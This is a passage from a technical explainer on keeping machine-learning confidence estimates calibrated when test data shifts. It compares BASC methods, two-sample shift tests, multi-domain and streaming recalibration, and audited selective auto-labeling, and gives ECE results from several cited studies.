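One version, BASC-TP, converts token probabilities directly. Another, BASC-L, first learns a score from the model's hidden states by predicting agreement. The study tested both on up to nine reasoning models, with calibration questions from either the test dataset or a different one. For the cross-language test, it split a multilingual mathematics dataset into groups such as Romance and non-Romance languages. The table gives average ECE.

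| Test questions | Calibration questions | Token probabilities | BASC-TP | BASC-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Mathematics | other mathematics dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Science and trivia | same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Science and trivia | other question dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Mathematics | other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |

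When the calibration questions came from a different mathematics dataset than the test questions, BASC-TP did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to correct, and BASC-L barely improved on them. Both methods still helped on science and trivia questions, but BASC-TP's ECE nearly doubled. BASC-TP assumes that a given token probability implies the same rate of agreement in every dataset, which evidently isn't true of the two mathematics datasets.

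BASC-TP did as well as or better than the other version when the datasets matched, but worse in every test where they differed. A developer who compares the two only on matching data may therefore choose the one that fails sooner.

The size of the shift depends on the model as well as the data. Qwen3-8B answered 95% of questions correctly on one mathematics dataset and 92% on the other. A version of Llama-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 87% and 46% correctly.

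One alternative is to ask the model each test question 100 times and use the share of agreeing answers as its confidence. This avoids the problem because it requires no calibration set. The ECE was 0.037 on mathematics in the main tests and 0.035 in the tests with shifted calibration data. But BASC is designed to avoid generating 100 responses to each test question.

### Detecting a difference

A developer can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between the sets, for example as the distance between their average features. It then shuffles the inputs between the two sets many times and measures the difference again each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the differences after shuffling, chance is unlikely to explain it.

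A domain discriminator trained on calibration and test inputs can do the same job. If e is its error rate on held-out inputs, half from each set, then apart from sampling error the total variation distance satisfies

d ≥ 1 − 2e.

In the two-group example, the best discriminator predicts "calibration" for group A and "test" for group B. It is wrong 20% of the time, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the true distance. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to an error rate of 45%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, that is about three standard errors below chance, so even a distance this small is detectable if the discriminator finds the difference.

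The inequality gives only a lower bound on the distance, so a discriminator that performs at chance doesn't prove that the calibration set is suitable.

What the developer compares also matters. The table shows three changes in the two-group example, each starting from the calibration mixture.

| Change | Test on inputs | Test on confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A falls from 80% to 20% of questions | detects it | no difference | −12 points |
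| Questions arrive in a new font that doesn't affect the answers | detects it | no difference | none |
| Correct answers in group A change, and accuracy there falls to 50% | no difference | no difference | −24 points |

In the first row, accuracy drops but confidence stays at 0.9, so a test on confidence can miss a harmful shift. The second row shows that a test on the inputs is sensitive to harmless changes. The font changes but is irrelevant to a(x), so by Dong and colleagues' theorem, the accuracy at each confidence level stays the same.

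The third row is a concept shift, in which both sets of inputs come from the same distribution. A two-sample test therefore raises an alarm only as often as it would by chance, and even the best discriminator is wrong half the time. Detecting the shift requires recent labels or other outside evidence, such as news of a changed diagnostic guideline.

### Calibrating on several domains

A developer who can't obtain inputs from the test distribution can use a more varied calibration set, which is more likely to overlap with it. In the two-group example, adding an equal number of questions from a source with 20% in group A brings the overall share of A to 50%. The average accuracy is then 0.70, and the gap to the test accuracy of 0.64 shrinks from 12 points to 6. A separate correction for each group would remove the gap.

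In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021), Gong, Lin and colleagues tested both ideas with labeled calibration images. On Office-Home, they trained a network on one style of picture, calibrated it on two others and tested it on the fourth. On DomainNet, they used two styles for training, three for calibration and one for testing. One method fits a single temperature to all the calibration images. Another sorts them into eight or nine clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives each test image the temperature of the nearest one. The table shows average ECE.

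| | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Temperature from the training styles | 0.105 | 0.169 |
| One temperature from the other styles | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| Oracle temperature | 0.039 | 0.020 |

The additional styles removed more than half of the calibration error on DomainNet without any data from the test style. They helped least when the test style was at one end of the range from crude drawings to photographs. When the test style was real-world photographs, the single temperature was worse than no calibration on both datasets (0.075 against 0.049 on Office-Home and 0.134 against 0.118 on DomainNet). This fits Gong and colleagues' analysis that the error depends on the overlap between the calibration and test distributions.

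They also report a much lower ECE on Office-Home than TransCal, with an average of their methods at 0.065 and TransCal at 0.154. But the TransCal figures come from an earlier study of adapted networks, which were far more overconfident before calibration, so the difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

Yu and colleagues predict a temperature for each input. They fit one temperature per calibration domain, then train a linear regression to predict these temperatures from the network's features. The method doesn't require domain labels at test time. The table gives a 50-layer network's average ECE on domains that were not used for calibration.

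| Unseen domains | Uncalibrated | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| RxRx1, cell images from new experiments | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmark photographs from new contributors | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The gain on cell images was large, although the calibration data came from only four experiments and the test data from 14 others. On landmark photographs, the method hardly helped, and its ECE was just as high on the calibration domains themselves (0.099). Calibrating on several domains thus helps when the differences in calibration between them can be predicted from the features.

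Both studies used labels from every calibration domain. A developer without labels could try the same approach by estimating accuracy separately in each domain or cluster, but neither study tested this. For developers with only one domain, Penso describes altering the calibration set to represent a generic shift. The success of this method depends on whether the alterations resemble the actual shift.

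### Refitting on recent inputs

When unlabeled test inputs keep arriving, a developer can recalibrate on the latest ones. The test inputs can also serve as the calibration set, which makes u and q identical. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* does this for large pretrained image models such as CLIP, which tend to be underconfident. It fits their temperature by matching their predictions on the test set to those of a second model trained for the task. The result is only as good as the second model's confidence on those inputs.

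With a continuous stream, the developer has to choose how far back to look. Suppose ten questions arrive each day, the share from group A starts near 50% and falls by one percentage point a day, and the developer knows the accuracy in each group. Each morning, the developer estimates that day's accuracy from the mix of groups over the preceding days. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

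| Window | Error from outdated inputs | Random error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 days | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 days | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 day | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The best window length depends on the speed of the drift, which the developer also has to estimate. Faster drift favors a shorter window, and after a sudden change it is best to discard all earlier data.

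Fitting a new temperature to the original model's outputs is safer than updating the model itself on the stream, because it doesn't change the model's answers and a bad batch affects the confidence only until the next refit. *GoTTA be Diverse* warns that repeated model updates can accumulate errors when successive inputs are similar or some classes dominate. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* uses skewed streams designed to make models collapse, and counts a model as collapsed if its error rate on clean images exceeds 95% after adapting to a stream.

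### Auditing a small labeled sample

Refitting on recent unlabeled inputs can't correct for a concept shift, but labeling a random sample of them can. A random sample of the test inputs has the test distribution, and its labels follow the current rule. In the two-group example, a standard test at the 5% level with 200 labels would have a 96% chance of detecting that the stated confidence of 0.76 is wrong.

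Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, use an audit to decide which of a model's answers to accept. They aim to keep the average error rate among accepted answers at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. The developer labels a random part of a pool of questions, and the method processes the rest.

1. Collect the audited answers that were wrong, with the model's uncertainty about each.
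2. For every other answer, calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of these known mistakes that the model was less uncertain about.
3. Accept the largest number j of the m remaining answers whose p-values are all at most 0.05 × (n + 1) / (n₀ + 1) × j / m, where n is the number of audited answers and n₀ the number of mistakes among them.

If an audit of 199 answers finds 19 mistakes, the factor (n + 1) / (n₀ + 1) is 10 and the limit is 0.5 × j/m. About 10% of the m answers are probably wrong, and each wrong answer has probability 0.5 × j/m of getting a p-value below the limit. The expected number of accepted mistakes is therefore about m × 0.1 × 0.5 × j/m = 0.05j, which is 5% of the accepted answers.

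In a test on difficult competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the target was for at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. The actual share was 4.7%, compared with 11.3% for a competing method that lacks this guarantee. On another mathematics dataset, with a smaller model and the same target, the method accepted 95% of all the correct answers, compared with 43% for the best alternative selection procedure.

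The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence isn't calibrated. Poor confidence only reduces the number of correct answers the method can accept. But the guarantee requires the audited answers and the remaining ones to come from the same distribution, which is true when the developer samples both from one pool. If new questions arrive after the audit, the labeled sample, which is itself a calibration set, may no longer match the test data, and the developer has to draw a new one.
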